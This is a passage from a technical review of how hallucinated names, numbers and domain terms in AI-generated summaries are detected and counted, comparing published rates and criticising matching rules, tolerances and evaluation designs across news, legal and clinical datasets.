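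Wrong entity boundaries can push the rate up or down. Shen, Liang and Xuan (2023), in *Mitigating Intrinsic Named Entity-Related Hallucinations of Abstractive Text Summarization*, noticed that their annotation software sometimes included a whole "which" clause in an entity, so they kept at most two words on either side of the key word. An entity with a clause attached will almost certainly look novel under exact matching, but it will almost certainly match under the shared-word rule, because one ordinary word from the clause is enough.

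The software may also give one name different types in the two texts. A one-sentence summary offers less context than a full article, so the software might label "Lincoln" a person in one and a city in the other. A program that requires the types to match will then count the name as a novel entity. Even without that requirement, type errors can affect the rate if the measure counts only some types. Nan and colleagues use seven types, which exclude products and creative works, so an invented film title affects their rate only if the software mislabels it as one of the seven, such as an organisation.

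Reproducing a result requires knowing which NER model was used, as well as which library. spaCy, for example, comes with several English models, so two papers that both report using it can extract different names from the same summary. *Just ClozE!* (2022), which proposes a fill-in-the-blank test of factual consistency, started with the small spaCy model that earlier question-answering measures used, then added a more accurate one built on the language model RoBERTa.

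Named-entity tools are often weaker outside English news. *Text Summarization of Czech News Articles Using Named Entities* (2021) reports an F1 score of 78.45% for a spaCy model trained on Czech, compared with 90.9% for the FLERT system that Akani and colleagues use for English. The two scores come from different test sets, and the Czech project chose spaCy partly for its speed, so language explains only some of the gap. Czech also changes the endings of names. Prague is "Praha" as the subject of a sentence but "Praze" after the word for "in", and neither exact nor shared-word matching connects the two. A program for Czech has to reduce names to their dictionary forms before matching them.

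It is unclear how often such mistakes occur in practice. Nan and colleagues checked ten summaries by hand, but journalists wrote all of them, so the check does not show how well the software handles the garbled names that a summarisation system can generate.

### Why published XSum rates range from 6% to 42%

The table lists the XSum rates for BART alongside the settings that produced them. It also includes PEGASUS results that help explain the differences.

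| Paper | System | Entities | Counts as a match | Test articles | Novel-entity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues | BART | seven types of name | any shared word sequence | filtered (7,574) | 6.1% |
| Nan and colleagues | PEGASUS | seven types of name | any shared word sequence | filtered (7,574) | 6.1% |
| Akani and colleagues | BART | names and quantities | same string or an alternative form | no filter reported | 27.7% |
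| Cao and colleagues | BART | names, dates and numbers | "found in source", no further rule | official test set | 42.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | BART | all named entities | same entity in both extracted lists | no filter reported | 45.9% |
| Xiao and Carenini | PEGASUS | all named entities | same entity in both extracted lists | full (11,333) | 58.8% |
| Xiao and Carenini | PEGASUS, retrained on filtered data | all named entities | same entity in both extracted lists | filtered (2,412) | 22.7% |

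#### The effect of matching

The reference summaries give the cleanest comparison, because they are the same for everyone and don't depend on a summarisation system. Nan and colleagues found that 20.7% of the names in XSum's references were novel, while Xiao and Carenini, who also used spaCy, found 60.2%.

Counting more types of entity explains some, but not most, of this gap. The references contain about 2.1 entities each by the first count and 2.7 by the second, so the extra types add roughly 0.6 per summary. If all of these were novel, the rate would rise from 21% to about 39%. At least 21 of the roughly 39 percentage points between the two papers are therefore likely to come from how they extract and match names. This calculation is rough because the papers may average differently, but it suggests that matching matters at least as much as the choice of types.

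For PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail, Nan and colleagues report a novel-entity rate of 0.9%, while Xiao and Carenini report 10.1%. Filtering cannot explain this difference, because the filter of Nan and colleagues removes only seven of the 11,490 test articles. The two versions of PEGASUS may not be identical, but it is hard to believe that one hallucinates eleven times as many names as the other.

#### From 6% to 28%

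Filtering has a large effect on XSum because it removes about a third of the test articles. Nan and colleagues do not report BART's rate on the full test set, but it can be estimated from the references. Xiao and Carenini found that PEGASUS had almost the same rate as the references it learned from, 58.8% against 60.2%. If BART's rate is also close to that of the references, it would be around 20% on the full test set under the rule of Nan and colleagues. Filtering would then account for about 14 of the 22 percentage points between their result and the 27.7% of Akani and colleagues, and quantities and differences in matching would account for the rest. Running one program on both sets of articles would measure the effect of filtering directly.

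There is some evidence that Akani and colleagues match names fairly leniently. Their rate for BART on CNN/DailyMail is 0.5%, the same as Nan and colleagues found, even though Akani and colleagues include quantities. Strict matching is therefore unlikely to explain their higher rate on XSum.

A novel-entity rate means little outside the setting in which it was measured. Nan and colleagues removed reference summaries with unmatched names from the training data, and report a rate of 1.8% for a BART model trained this way. Zhang and colleagues tested the same method and found a rate of 29.5%. The method reduced the rate in both papers, but the rates they report for it differ by a factor of 16.

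#### From 28% to 42%

Akani and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both include quantities, and neither reports filtering the test articles. The most obvious remaining difference is that Akani and colleagues accept alternative forms of an entity, while Cao and colleagues say only that their figure is the percentage of entities not found in the source. A stricter match would raise the rate, particularly for dates and numbers, but the papers may also differ in their NER software, their averaging and the way they generated summaries. They do not give enough detail to work out how much each difference contributes to the gap of 14 percentage points.

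The hallucination rate from human annotation falls between the two rates. Annotators working with Cao and colleagues judged 32% of the entities in 800 BART summaries to be hallucinated. About 2% of all entities were intrinsic hallucinations, such as a number from the article attached to the wrong event. A search would find those in the source, so it is fairer to compare a novel-entity rate with the remaining 30%.

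The 42% figure probably reflects stricter matching than a simple check of whether each entity appears in the source, or a different set of summaries and entities, so the extra 12 percentage points are not necessarily all false alarms. Cao and colleagues tested such a check, and it agreed with the annotators on 93% of the entities in their test sample. About 31% of the entities in that comparison, which leaves out the intrinsic errors, were hallucinated, so the check would have flagged only about 38% even if all the disagreements were false alarms.

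Akani and colleagues' program may misclassify individual entities even though 28% is close to 30%. It could get the right total by flagging some harmless variants and missing an equal number of invented first names. Detecting these errors requires labels on individual entities.

### What to report with a rate

For another researcher to reproduce a novel-entity rate, the report needs to include:

- the NER model and its version, as well as the library
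- the entity types it keeps
- whether the program searches the source text or a list of extracted entities
- every matching rule, including any stop words, acronym lists and aliases
- whether repeated names count once or every time
- how it averages over summaries and handles those without entities
- which test articles it uses, and how many a filter removed
- the system's version and settings for generating text

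Publishing the code documents most of this list more reliably than describing the method in words. For instance, "a match on any part of the name" does not specify whether matching "University" alone is enough.

On a public dataset, it also helps to run the same program on the human-written reference summaries and publish that rate next to the system's. Because everyone has the same references, a difference between two papers' reference rates must come from how they measured it. If one paper reported a reference rate of 21% and another reported 60%, readers would know not to compare the systems' rates directly.

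## Dates, numbers and amounts of money

Researchers disagree about whether a novel-entity rate should include quantities. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, consider quantities excellent for studying hallucination. Readers may not notice a wrong number unless it is very far off, so an automatic check is useful. Writers also rarely replace a number with a pronoun or description, as they often do with a person's name, so a program can search for the number without first working out what "she" or "the captain" refers to.

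Nan and colleagues left quantities out because they are hard to match, but their own examples include differences in amounts that a names-only rate can't detect. Three versions of BART summarised an article about repairs to a cathedral. One summary mentioned more than £5m in donations, another a £7m project and the third a £5m fundraising campaign. According to the reference summary, the cathedral had raised more than 90% of a £7m target.

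A novel-entity rate that excludes quantities also misses a large part of what summaries contain. Zhao and colleagues found at least one quantity in 55% of XSum's summaries. Dates (29% of summaries) and plain numbers (25%) were the most common, while amounts of money appeared in only 4%.

### How numbers change on the way into a summary

In *NumHG*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 27,746 news articles with exactly one number in the headline, hid that number, and asked annotators to write down the operation that recovers it from the article. One headline says that gunmen in Mexico killed 35 people. The article doesn't give this total, but it reports 19 deaths in one city and 16 in another.

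| How the headline's number comes from the article | Share |
|---|---|
| Copied unchanged | 65.0% |
| Number word turned into digits ("nineteen" → 19) | 17.4% |
| Digits rewritten in another form (6,000 → 6k) | 8.3% |
| Added, subtracted, multiplied or divided | 4.9% |
| Rounded | 3.1% |
| Taken as a longer span of text | 1.3% |

A search for identical digits would therefore flag about a third of these numbers even though they are correct. Converting number words to digits and standardising formats would match most of them, leaving about 8% that can be matched only by allowing for rounding or arithmetic. Headlines tend to use digits, so conversions from words are probably less common in ordinary summaries.

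Language models change numbers in similar ways. Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, had several models summarise the section of US companies' annual reports in which managers discuss the year's results. About 24% of the numbers in Claude 2's summaries did not appear in the report, compared with 8% for GPT-4 (both models date from 2023). The researchers checked the models' numbers by hand and found hallucinations only about 5% of the time, so most of the numbers Claude 2 introduced were probably harmless. They note that both models often rounded figures or calculated differences between them.

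A count of the numbers in a summary that are missing from the source can still be useful for comparing systems. *ECTSum* (2022) applies one to summaries of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. Its measure, Num-Prec, is precision-source restricted to numbers. Converted to novel-number rates, the results range from 41% for BART to 8% for the paper's own system, which replaces numbers with placeholders while it rewords a sentence. Ten financial experts compared 75 pairs of summaries from that system and from LED, a long-document model whose rate was 32%. They judged the paper's system more factually correct in 45 cases and LED in 18. The experts' preference agrees with the count, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

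### Converting values and units

The program normalises every quantity into a value and a unit before comparing them. "£2.4m", "2.4 million pounds" and "£2,400,000" all become 2,400,000 and "pounds". The program has to identify complete numbers first, because a plain text search for "40" also matches part of "1,240". It then converts number words, removes the commas between thousands and expands abbreviations such as "m" and "bn".

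Some units have a fixed conversion. A kilometre is always 1,000 metres, and 150 basis points are 1.5 percentage points. Currencies are harder to convert because exchange rates change. If the article gives an amount in pounds and the summary gives it in dollars, the program needs the rate for the right day.

Discarding the unit is simpler, but it hides serious errors. A program that compares only the digits would accept "£2.4bn" for "£2.4m". *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about US company filings, lists several such errors: confusing millions with billions, percentages with basis points, one currency with another, and quarterly with annual figures.

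### The Quantity Hallucination Index and its tolerances

Katwe and colleagues designed the Quantity Hallucination Index (QHI) as a companion to their Entity Hallucination Index. QHI finds quantities using NER and text patterns, then compares them in four ways, any one of which is enough to establish a match.

| Kind of match | What it is meant to accept | What it can also accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, after normalisation | "2,500" → "2.5K" | the right number for the wrong fact |
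| Within 5% | 1,240 → 1,200 | 2026 → 1950 |
| Derived by arithmetic | $1.2bn and $1.3bn in two quarters → $2.5bn for the half-year | an invented figure that happens to equal a sum |
| Temporal | "last Tuesday" → the calendar date | a wrong date, if "last Tuesday" comes from an old quotation |

#### Rounding

The 5% margin works for the hospital trial in Leeds, where the summary gives 1,200 patients and the article gives 1,240, a difference of 3.2%. It fails for years. Five per cent of 2026 is about 101, so every year from 1925 to 2127 counts as a match for 2026, including 1950. The published rules make no exception for years. Adding one would be simple, but the margin is also too wide for other quantities. It accepts an interest rate of 5.5% as a match for 5.25%, and 25 deaths as a match for 24.

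The 5% rule would accept an error in a system's summary that Zhao and colleagues used as a test example. The article reported 1,440 cuts to savings rates in a year, and the summary gave the number as "more than 1,500". The rule would accept 1,500 because it is only 4.2% too high, but all three people who compared the summary with a version that gave "more than 1,000" considered the second version more faithful.

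A better rule would round the source's value to the precision of the output. Rounded to the nearest hundred, 1,240 becomes 1,200, but 1,260 becomes 1,300. This rule rejects both the wrong interest rate and the wrong death toll. It also accepts "about 1,000" for 1,240, a reasonable approximation that the 5% margin rejects. Years would still need an exemption, because the rule would otherwise accept 2000 for 2026, and phrases such as "more than" need a separate check that the direction is right.

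Small numerical errors are hard to catch, even for a detector trained for the task. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, trained a detector to check answers about company filings. It caught 90% of unsupported claims overall, but only 71.4% of wrong values within 5% of the correct one. A rule that accepts any value within 5% of the correct one would miss all of these errors. When their system recalculates a figure such as a profit margin, it allows a difference of only 0.5%.

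Tolerance is riskier in documents with many numbers, because each number adds another range of acceptable values. Suppose a source's numbers are scattered at random over five orders of magnitude, and the program ignores units. If the source contained 14 numbers, the average for an article in NumHG, an invented number in the same range would have about an 11% chance of falling within 5% of at least one of them. With 480 numbers, roughly the average for the annual-report sections that Cao, Raman and colleagues used, the chance would be about 98%. Requiring the units to match would lower both figures, but a 5% margin is clearly unsuitable for long financial documents.

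#### Totals, differences and relative dates

Arithmetic creates even more chances for a false match. Fourteen numbers form 91 pairs, whose sums and differences add 182 values to match. With 480 numbers, arithmetic adds about 230,000. A program should therefore combine only numbers that belong together, such as the same company's revenue in two consecutive quarters. Guo and colleagues limit the possibilities with 47 templates for common financial formulas and fill in the values from cells in the source's tables.

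A summary can include a derived quantity when the source has no numbers to calculate it from. If an article reports only that profits doubled, QHI cannot confirm a summary that gives the increase as 100%. Katwe and colleagues list this as a known failure.

A program can check a date that a summary has worked out from a relative one only if it has the article's publication date, which datasets do not always keep with the text. For example, an article published on 2 January 2026 may refer to "last month", and a summary can correctly turn this into December 2025. Without the publication date, the program has to either count the correct date as novel or accept a date it cannot check.

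#### Agreement with human scores

QHI applies the Entity Hallucination Index formula to the matched quantities, so it has the same faults. For example, one of the paper's case studies gives a QHI of 0.95, although the formula's maximum is 0.644.

Katwe and colleagues compared QHI with expert ratings of 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Across the 16 systems, QHI had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the average of the ratings for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. Its correlation with consistency, the rating closest to faithfulness, was only 0.07. For individual summaries it was 0.08.

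Even 0.39 is weak evidence, because a correlation among only 16 systems must reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level. The ratings also limit the comparison, since 82% of the summaries received full marks for consistency. The weak results may also be due more to the formula than to the matching rules. But on these results, QHI does not help identify which summaries contain wrong numbers.

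### HERMAN

Zhao and colleagues trained a model to judge from context whether a quantity is correct. Their system, HERMAN, covers seven types: dates, times, percentages, amounts of money, measurements, ordinals such as "third", and plain numbers.

To train it, they made summaries with known errors from XSum. They used spaCy to find the quantities in each article and its reference summary, and labelled the original summary "verified". They then made an "unverified" copy by replacing its quantities with others of the same type, such as a date with another date, chosen at random from the article. If the article had no suitable replacement, they dropped both versions. This produced 190,370 training examples.

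All the substituted numbers come from the article, so none of them would count as novel entities. HERMAN is therefore trained to detect errors that a novel-entity count misses, in which the number appears in the source but refers to something else.

#### The model and its accuracy

HERMAN has two recurrent networks. One reads the first 400 tokens (words or punctuation marks) of the article, and the other reads the summary, using an attention mechanism to draw on relevant parts of the article. A final layer tags each word in the summary as part of a verified quantity, part of an unverified quantity, or neither. It picks the most probable sequence of tags for the whole summary instead of tagging each word separately. A separate classifier gives the summary an overall score between 0 and 1. During training, errors in the tags are weighted 0.66 and the error in the overall score 0.34.

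The classifier labelled about 80% of test summaries correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Replacing its word representations with those from BERT made almost no difference but tripled the training time.

That 80% is hard to interpret because of how XSum's references were written. Zhao and colleagues report that fewer than 16% of the test references have quantities that also appear in the article. Since 55% of the summaries contain a quantity, at most about 29% of those that do have one that also appears in the article. The training data nevertheless labels all the original summaries as verified, while the quantities in the unverified copies always come from the article. In this dataset, a number's absence from the article is therefore evidence that it is labelled "verified".

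A classifier could use this by applying a crude rule that labels a summary verified whenever none of its quantities appears in the article. It would correctly label nearly all the altered summaries and roughly 70% of the originals, for an accuracy above 80%. HERMAN may well have learned something more useful, but its accuracy on this test does not show that it did.

#### Re-ranking

HERMAN can also choose between alternative summaries. Summarisers often use beam search, which builds several candidates in parallel and normally outputs the most probable one. HERMAN instead selects the one with the highest verification score. Zhao and colleagues tried this with BART, TConvS2S and a BERT-based summariser. They compared the classifier's score with one based on the average probabilities of the tags, and the classifier's score generally gave better results.

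After re-ranking, only 17% of BART's original first choices stayed at the top. BART's ROUGE-1 precision rose from 41.5 to 43.5 but its recall fell from 49.6 to 47.9, so F1 rose only from 44.6 to 44.8. Choosing the shortest candidate raised F1 to 45.4, although those summaries contained fewer quantities. ROUGE is weak evidence of faithfulness here because the reference summaries contain so many quantities that are not in the articles.

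The human evaluation tested faithfulness more directly. Three volunteers each compared 37 pairs of summaries, one original and one re-ranked, which differed almost only in one quantity. They read the article with its reference summary added back, and chose the summary whose quantity was more faithful. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring the re-ranked summary in 12 and the original in seven. The other 18 pairs split evenly.

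If there were no real difference, the re-ranked summaries would still win at least 12 of 19 about 18% of the time. The preferred summary was also not always correct. In 21 of the pairs, at least two volunteers thought both summaries were equally unfaithful. One article reported that a tax on insurance would rise from 6% to 9.5%. The original summary described an increase "by 9%" and the re-ranked one an increase "by 9.5%". All three volunteers preferred the second, although the actual increase was 3.5 percentage points. In another pair, HERMAN ranked a summary about the death of a six-year-old girl above one that correctly gave her age as three.

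### How encoders represent numbers

Wrong numbers in a summary might originate before the system starts to write. Many summarisers have an encoder, which turns the article into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which generates the summary from these vectors. If the vectors do not preserve a quantity's value, the decoder may have trouble reproducing it.

White (2022), in *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models*, tested the encoders of eight summarisers, including versions of BART, PEGASUS and T5. White gave them short strings such as "10.3%" and "15.3 billion", then trained a small network to work out the quantity from the encoder's output alone. There were six tasks:

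- recovering a percentage
- recovering a number of basis points
- recovering a value written with a word such as "billion"
- recovering both ends of a range
- adding numbers
- identifying the unit from 173 possibilities

The encoders usually did better than random vectors, but for percentages up to 99.9, four of the eight produced larger errors. In one version of the units task, the network also identified 99.5% of units correctly from random vectors, but only 44% from a BART encoder fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. No encoder was best on every task, and the ordinary BERT model often beat the summarisers.

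White argues that poor representations contribute to hallucinated quantities, but did not test whether the systems with the worst encoders hallucinate the most numbers. The link is uncertain because most numbers in a summary only need to be copied, and a summariser can copy the digits of "15.3 billion" without representing how large the number is. Copying numbers reliably and representing their size may be largely separate abilities.

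### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Mistral-7B to work through an article's topic, entities and arithmetic before writing a headline. The number in its headline matched the reference in 77% of NumHG articles, compared with 72% for BART. On XSum, the figures were 39% and 29%.

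Many of the reference numbers in XSum are not in the article, and a summary can also use a different number correctly, so the low XSum results do not mean that most of the numbers were false. Huang and colleagues found that ranking systems by agreement with the reference can even put them in the wrong order. Of the five systems they tested, BART matched the reference number most often, at 70%, but scored only 59% when graduate students judged whether its numbers were correct. BRIO matched the reference 67% of the time and scored 79% with the students.

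A language model can check a summary's numbers against the source without a reference summary. *LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) uses one to calculate a score called Numeric Grounding. Differences in format don't lower the score, but a correct value with the wrong unit, company, measure or reporting period doesn't get full marks. The paper's summarisation method, with GPT-5-nano, scored 74 out of 100 for summaries about companies' revenue and expenses, and 82 for summaries about cash and debt. These are average ratings, so a score of 74 does not mean that 26% of the numbers were wrong.

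Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested whether training on financial text makes a model handle numbers more accurately. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and trained a second version on financial questions and arithmetic as well. The original model and the two fine-tuned versions then summarised 240 financial texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts. The table gives the share of summaries that the automatic detector flagged for an invented amount of money.

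| Model | Sources without amounts | Sources with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| Trained on financial writing | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Also trained on questions and arithmetic | 90.0% | 91.7% |

The first column is more reliable because any amount of money in a summary is unsupported if the source contains none. In the second column, the detector also flagged amounts that the model had copied correctly, and Li and Liu attribute the original model's 11.7% to this fault.

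Li and Liu conclude that arithmetic training made the problem worse, but the rise in the overall rate, from 82.5% to 90.8% (the abstract gives 98%), comes entirely from sources with amounts, where the detector produces false positives. On the other sources, the rate fell slightly. The damage from the financial training itself is much clearer, with the problem appearing in 116 of 120 summaries, compared with one of 120 from the original model.

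The fine-tuned models had memorised stock phrases. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the second version's summaries, whatever the source was about. A novel-entity rate would need to include amounts of money, not just names, to catch this. Because these models are small, the results show a risk of fine-tuning but can't be used to estimate how often the strongest current models invent numbers.

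## Legal, medical and scientific terms

General-purpose NER software finds only the types of entity that people labelled in its training data, which is mostly news, broadcasts and web pages. spaCy's English models have 18 types, including people, places, dates and laws, but none for diseases, drugs or genes. If a medical summary contains an invented diagnosis, the software will probably skip it, and the novel-entity rate will not rise.

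When the software does find a technical term, it may get the boundaries or the type wrong. It may extract only the year from "Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934". The human genes MET and REST look like the acronyms of organisations, and a search that ignores capitals will find "met" and "rest" in almost any article. Katwe and colleagues list chemical formulas, gene names and legal citations among the terms that their general-purpose NER may fail to parse. Their "legal" test set consists of CNN and Daily Mail stories on legal topics, so their results provide little evidence about real citations.

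In these fields, specialised tools replace general ones in both steps of the procedure. An NER model trained on annotated text from the field finds the terms, and a specialist vocabulary is used to identify synonyms. Medicine has had such vocabularies for decades, but legal researchers have often had to use general software.

### Court judgments

Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2023), in *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement*, tested summarisers on 100 judgments of the Indian Supreme Court, with an average length of about 4,800 words. They used two measures:

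NEPrec = named entities in the summary that are also in the judgment / named entities in the summary

NumPrec = numbers in the summary that are also in the judgment / numbers in the summary

Both are forms of precision-source, so subtracting them from 100% gives the novel-name and novel-number rates.

| Model | NEPrec | Novel names | NumPrec | Novel numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, given a target length | 91.7% | 8.3% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
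| ChatGPT, prompted with "Tl;Dr" | 86.1% | 13.9% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Davinci, given a target length | 89.6% | 10.4% | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| Davinci, prompted with "Tl;Dr" | 83.3% | 16.7% | 91.2% | 8.8% |
| LegPegasus | 84.3% | 15.7% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| LegPegasus-IN | 85.4% | 14.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| LegLED | 72.0% | 28.0% | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| LegLED-IN | 82.8% | 17.2% | 97.7% | 2.3% |

ChatGPT (here GPT-3.5) and Davinci are general language models from OpenAI. LegPegasus and LegLED are summarisers that their developers fine-tuned on about 2,700 litigation releases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The researchers trained the "IN" versions further on 7,030 Indian judgments.

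Deroy and colleagues used spaCy to find the names, and warn that it is hard to identify every type of entity in Indian legal text. The names column therefore includes both names that the model invented and names that spaCy misread. This could explain why further training on Indian judgments removed nine-tenths of LegPegasus's novel numbers but hardly any of its novel names.

Small differences between the models mean little. In *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement*, Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024) ran ChatGPT on the same 100 judgments with nearly the same prompt and got a novel-name rate of 9.9% instead of 8.3%. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger but also outdated model, had rates of 5.8% for names and 2.2% for numbers.

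#### American courts in Indian and British cases

LegLED's rates are high because it adds American courts and laws to summaries of Indian and British cases. It attributed the judgment in an Indian contempt-of-court case to a federal court in New York and listed violations of the US Securities Act of 1933 among the offences. It made the same kind of error with UK Supreme Court judgments. In one summary, Lord Neuberger, a British judge, agreed to a court order that permanently barred him from breaking American securities law.

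Deroy and colleagues attribute these errors to the SEC releases in LegLED's training data. After the model had further training on Indian or British judgments, they no longer saw any American courts or statutes in its summaries.

A novel-entity count works well for catching this kind of error, because nothing in the source resembles a New York court. But LegLED also invented a "U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Madras", and a rule that accepts any shared word would match it to the Madras High Court.

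The count also reflected the improvement poorly. Further training removed the invented American courts from LegLED's summaries of the British judgments, but the novel-name rate fell only from 12.6% to 11.8%. Either those courts were a small share of the names the program flagged, or other unmatched names replaced them.

#### Clause 4.5 and other numbers

In one British case, the Serious Organised Crime Agency tried to recover money from a woman. Davinci's summary gave the amount as £4.5m. The judgment mentions "US $2.5m" and a "Clause 4.5" in a settlement deed, and Deroy and colleagues suspect that the model confused the two. A check that matches only numbers would accept 4.5 because it appears in the judgment, but one that also compares currency and scale would reject £4.5m.

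Judgments contain many numbers that can cause such accidental matches, including dates and paragraph, clause and section numbers. A high NumPrec is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy for a long judgment than for a short news story.

Statutes need a stricter comparison than names or numbers. ChatGPT's summary of one Indian case stated that a magistrate had convicted a man under Section 387 of the Indian Penal Code, but the judgment never mentions that section. If the judgment cites any other section of the Code, a partial match on the Code's name will accept the citation. A better program would split each citation into the act, its year and the section, and require all three to agree. It would also need to recognise legal abbreviations. In the contempt case, the judgment refers to "ss. 4 and 5" of an act, which ChatGPT's summary correctly writes as "sections 4 and 5".

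No matching rule would have caught the worst error in that case. ChatGPT's summary named four people as the appellants and reported that the court had found them guilty of contempt. The four people were actually the appellants' lawyers. All four names are in the judgment, so NEPrec counts them as correct.

### Matching medical concepts

Medical terms have many synonyms, which often share no words. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains, combines many medical vocabularies and gives each concept an identifier. "Myocardial infarction", "MI" and "heart attack" all have the identifier C0027051.

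Matching by concept is entity linking with UMLS as the knowledge base. The program replaces each medical term in the source and the output with its concept's identifier, then compares the identifiers. As with other entity linking, the weak point is choosing the right concept. "MI" can also stand for mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve, and a wrong choice can make the program flag a term that the source supports or miss one that it doesn't.

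Katwe and colleagues give an example in which a good summary of a medical text uses correct synonyms, such as "heart attack" and the brand name Glucophage, while a bad one contains invented conditions. A higher score on their Entity Hallucination Index (EHI) is meant to indicate a better summary.

| Matching | Good summary | Bad summary |
|---|---|---|
| By wording | 0.272 | 0.298 |
| By UMLS concept | 0.470 | 0.345 |

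Matching entities by wording ranked the bad summary higher, and matching them by concept reversed the order. With concept matching, the share of the good summary's entities that had no match in either the source or the reference fell from 100% to 22%. The paper's composite score, which adds relations and quantities, still put the bad summary marginally ahead, at 0.357 against 0.353.

The researchers chose this example to show the benefit of UMLS, but UMLS had a much smaller effect on ordinary text. Scores rose for 88% of 50 biomedical articles from PubMed, but the mean gain was only 0.007 and the largest was 0.11. Summaries of research papers probably reuse most of the paper's own terms, which leaves few synonyms to resolve. The higher scores are also not necessarily more accurate, because accepting more matches tends to raise EHI whether or not the matches are right, and the test did not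 compare the scores with human judgements.

#### Similarity instead of identifiers

Doctors' notes contain shorthand that no vocabulary lists in full, so Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024) match terms by similarity in *SPEER*. They use SapBERT, a language model trained to give medical synonyms similar vectors, and count two terms as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their vectors (how closely the vectors point in the same direction) is at least 0.75. They chose this threshold by labelling 1,000 pairs of terms by hand.

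The method connects "WBC" with "white blood cell", but it also connects "WBC count", a blood test, with "leukocytosis", an abnormally high result on that test. If the notes report a normal count and the summary diagnoses leukocytosis, the method will match the invented diagnosis to the count in the notes.

### Rates in clinical and biomedical summaries

Discharge summaries are much denser in entities than news summaries. *What's in a Summary?* (Adams et al., 2021) examines the section in which a doctor recounts a patient's time in hospital. Medical terms make up 20.9% of the words in these accounts, compared with 14.1% in the notes they summarise. Each account in the records studied mentions about 36 problems, tests and treatments, so one invented drug would change the novel-entity rate by about three percentage points. In a news summary with two entities, one invented name makes the rate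 50%.

#### The doctors' own summaries

Models trained on doctors' summaries face the same difficulty as those trained on XSum. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) uses MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, with the doctor's summary as the reference and all the earlier notes as the source. Amazon's medical NER software extracts the entities, which are then matched using both similarity of wording and codes from two standard vocabularies, ICD-10 for diagnoses and RxNorm for drugs. This method can match "IUFD" (intrauterine fetal death) with "stillbirth", for example.

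Even with this help, only 60% of the entities in the doctors' accounts had a match in the notes. One doctor wrote that a patient had received two kinds of Robitussin, one with codeine, for a cough. The notes that best match this sentence mention the cough but neither drug. The doctor was probably right, since MIMIC-III does not contain all of a patient's notes. In another account, a doctor wrote that a tube "was removed without complications", and "complications" counted as an unsupported entity although the doctor was reporting that there were none.

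#### Generated summaries

Adams and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 167,000 hospital admissions and measured the share of medical terms in its summaries that had no synonym in the notes. The rate was 11.6% on MIMIC-III, and 9.9% and 16.1% on records from two periods at a New York hospital. The MIMIC-III rate is far below the doctors' 40%, but the two studies used different NER software and matching rules, and Mistral-7B was trained on the New York records rather than MIMIC-III's incomplete ones.

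*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) compares summaries by doctors and language models under the same standard. Two medical experts found 286 hallucinations, including 52 unsupported conditions, in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients, and 114 in 100 summaries from language models. The higher count doesn't mean that the doctors were less accurate, because the experts checked the summaries against only one section of the record, and the doctors knew more than that section contains. The experts also agreed on only about half of the errors in the doctors' summaries.

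Agreement is also a problem in more recent work. In *CARE* (2026), which tests a safety check for medical summaries, each annotator marked only 2 to 32 sentences per dataset as hallucinated. Pairs of clinicians agreed on which sentences these were with an F1 of 0.44 to 0.80.

The choice of entity types also matters for medical summaries. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) describes a summary in which Qwen2.5, an open language model, gave a patient's age as 45, although the hospital report did not state an age. Software that extracts only problems, tests and treatments would miss the added age, but general NER would probably find it, so a clinical evaluation should run both.

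#### Research papers

Alambo, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature*, calculated precision-source for summaries of biomedical research. They identified entities with SciSpacy, a version of spaCy for scientific text, using a model trained to recognise diseases and chemicals, so the count did not include genes.

| Model | Precision-source | Novel-entity rate |
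|---|---|---|
| LED | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| BART | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| T5 | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| BigBird | 34.3% | 65.7% |
| PEGASUS | 33.8% | 66.2% |

These rates are far higher than BART's 0.5% on CNN/DailyMail. The models may well have invented many terms, but the paper describes no rule for synonyms or abbreviations. If an article uses "acetylsalicylic acid" and its summary uses "aspirin", the method may count a correct term as a hallucination. Only a check of the flagged terms could show how much of the 41% to 66% is hallucination.

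### New terms that are correct

Many clinical documents are supposed to use different words from their source. A summary for a patient replaces technical terms with everyday ones, and a doctor's note does the opposite.

In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at the clinical software company Augnito had a language model write notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients, then compared two automatic judges of those notes. The first rejected every claim that the conversation did not explicitly state. The second could look up medical vocabularies and was told to accept synonyms and reasonable medical inferences.

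| Judge | Average share of claims rejected |
|---|---|
| Literal | 35.2% |
| Allows synonyms and inferences | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

The literal judge rejected "postprandial" pain where the patient had described pain after eating, and lisinopril where the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. Both are false alarms that concept matching would remove.

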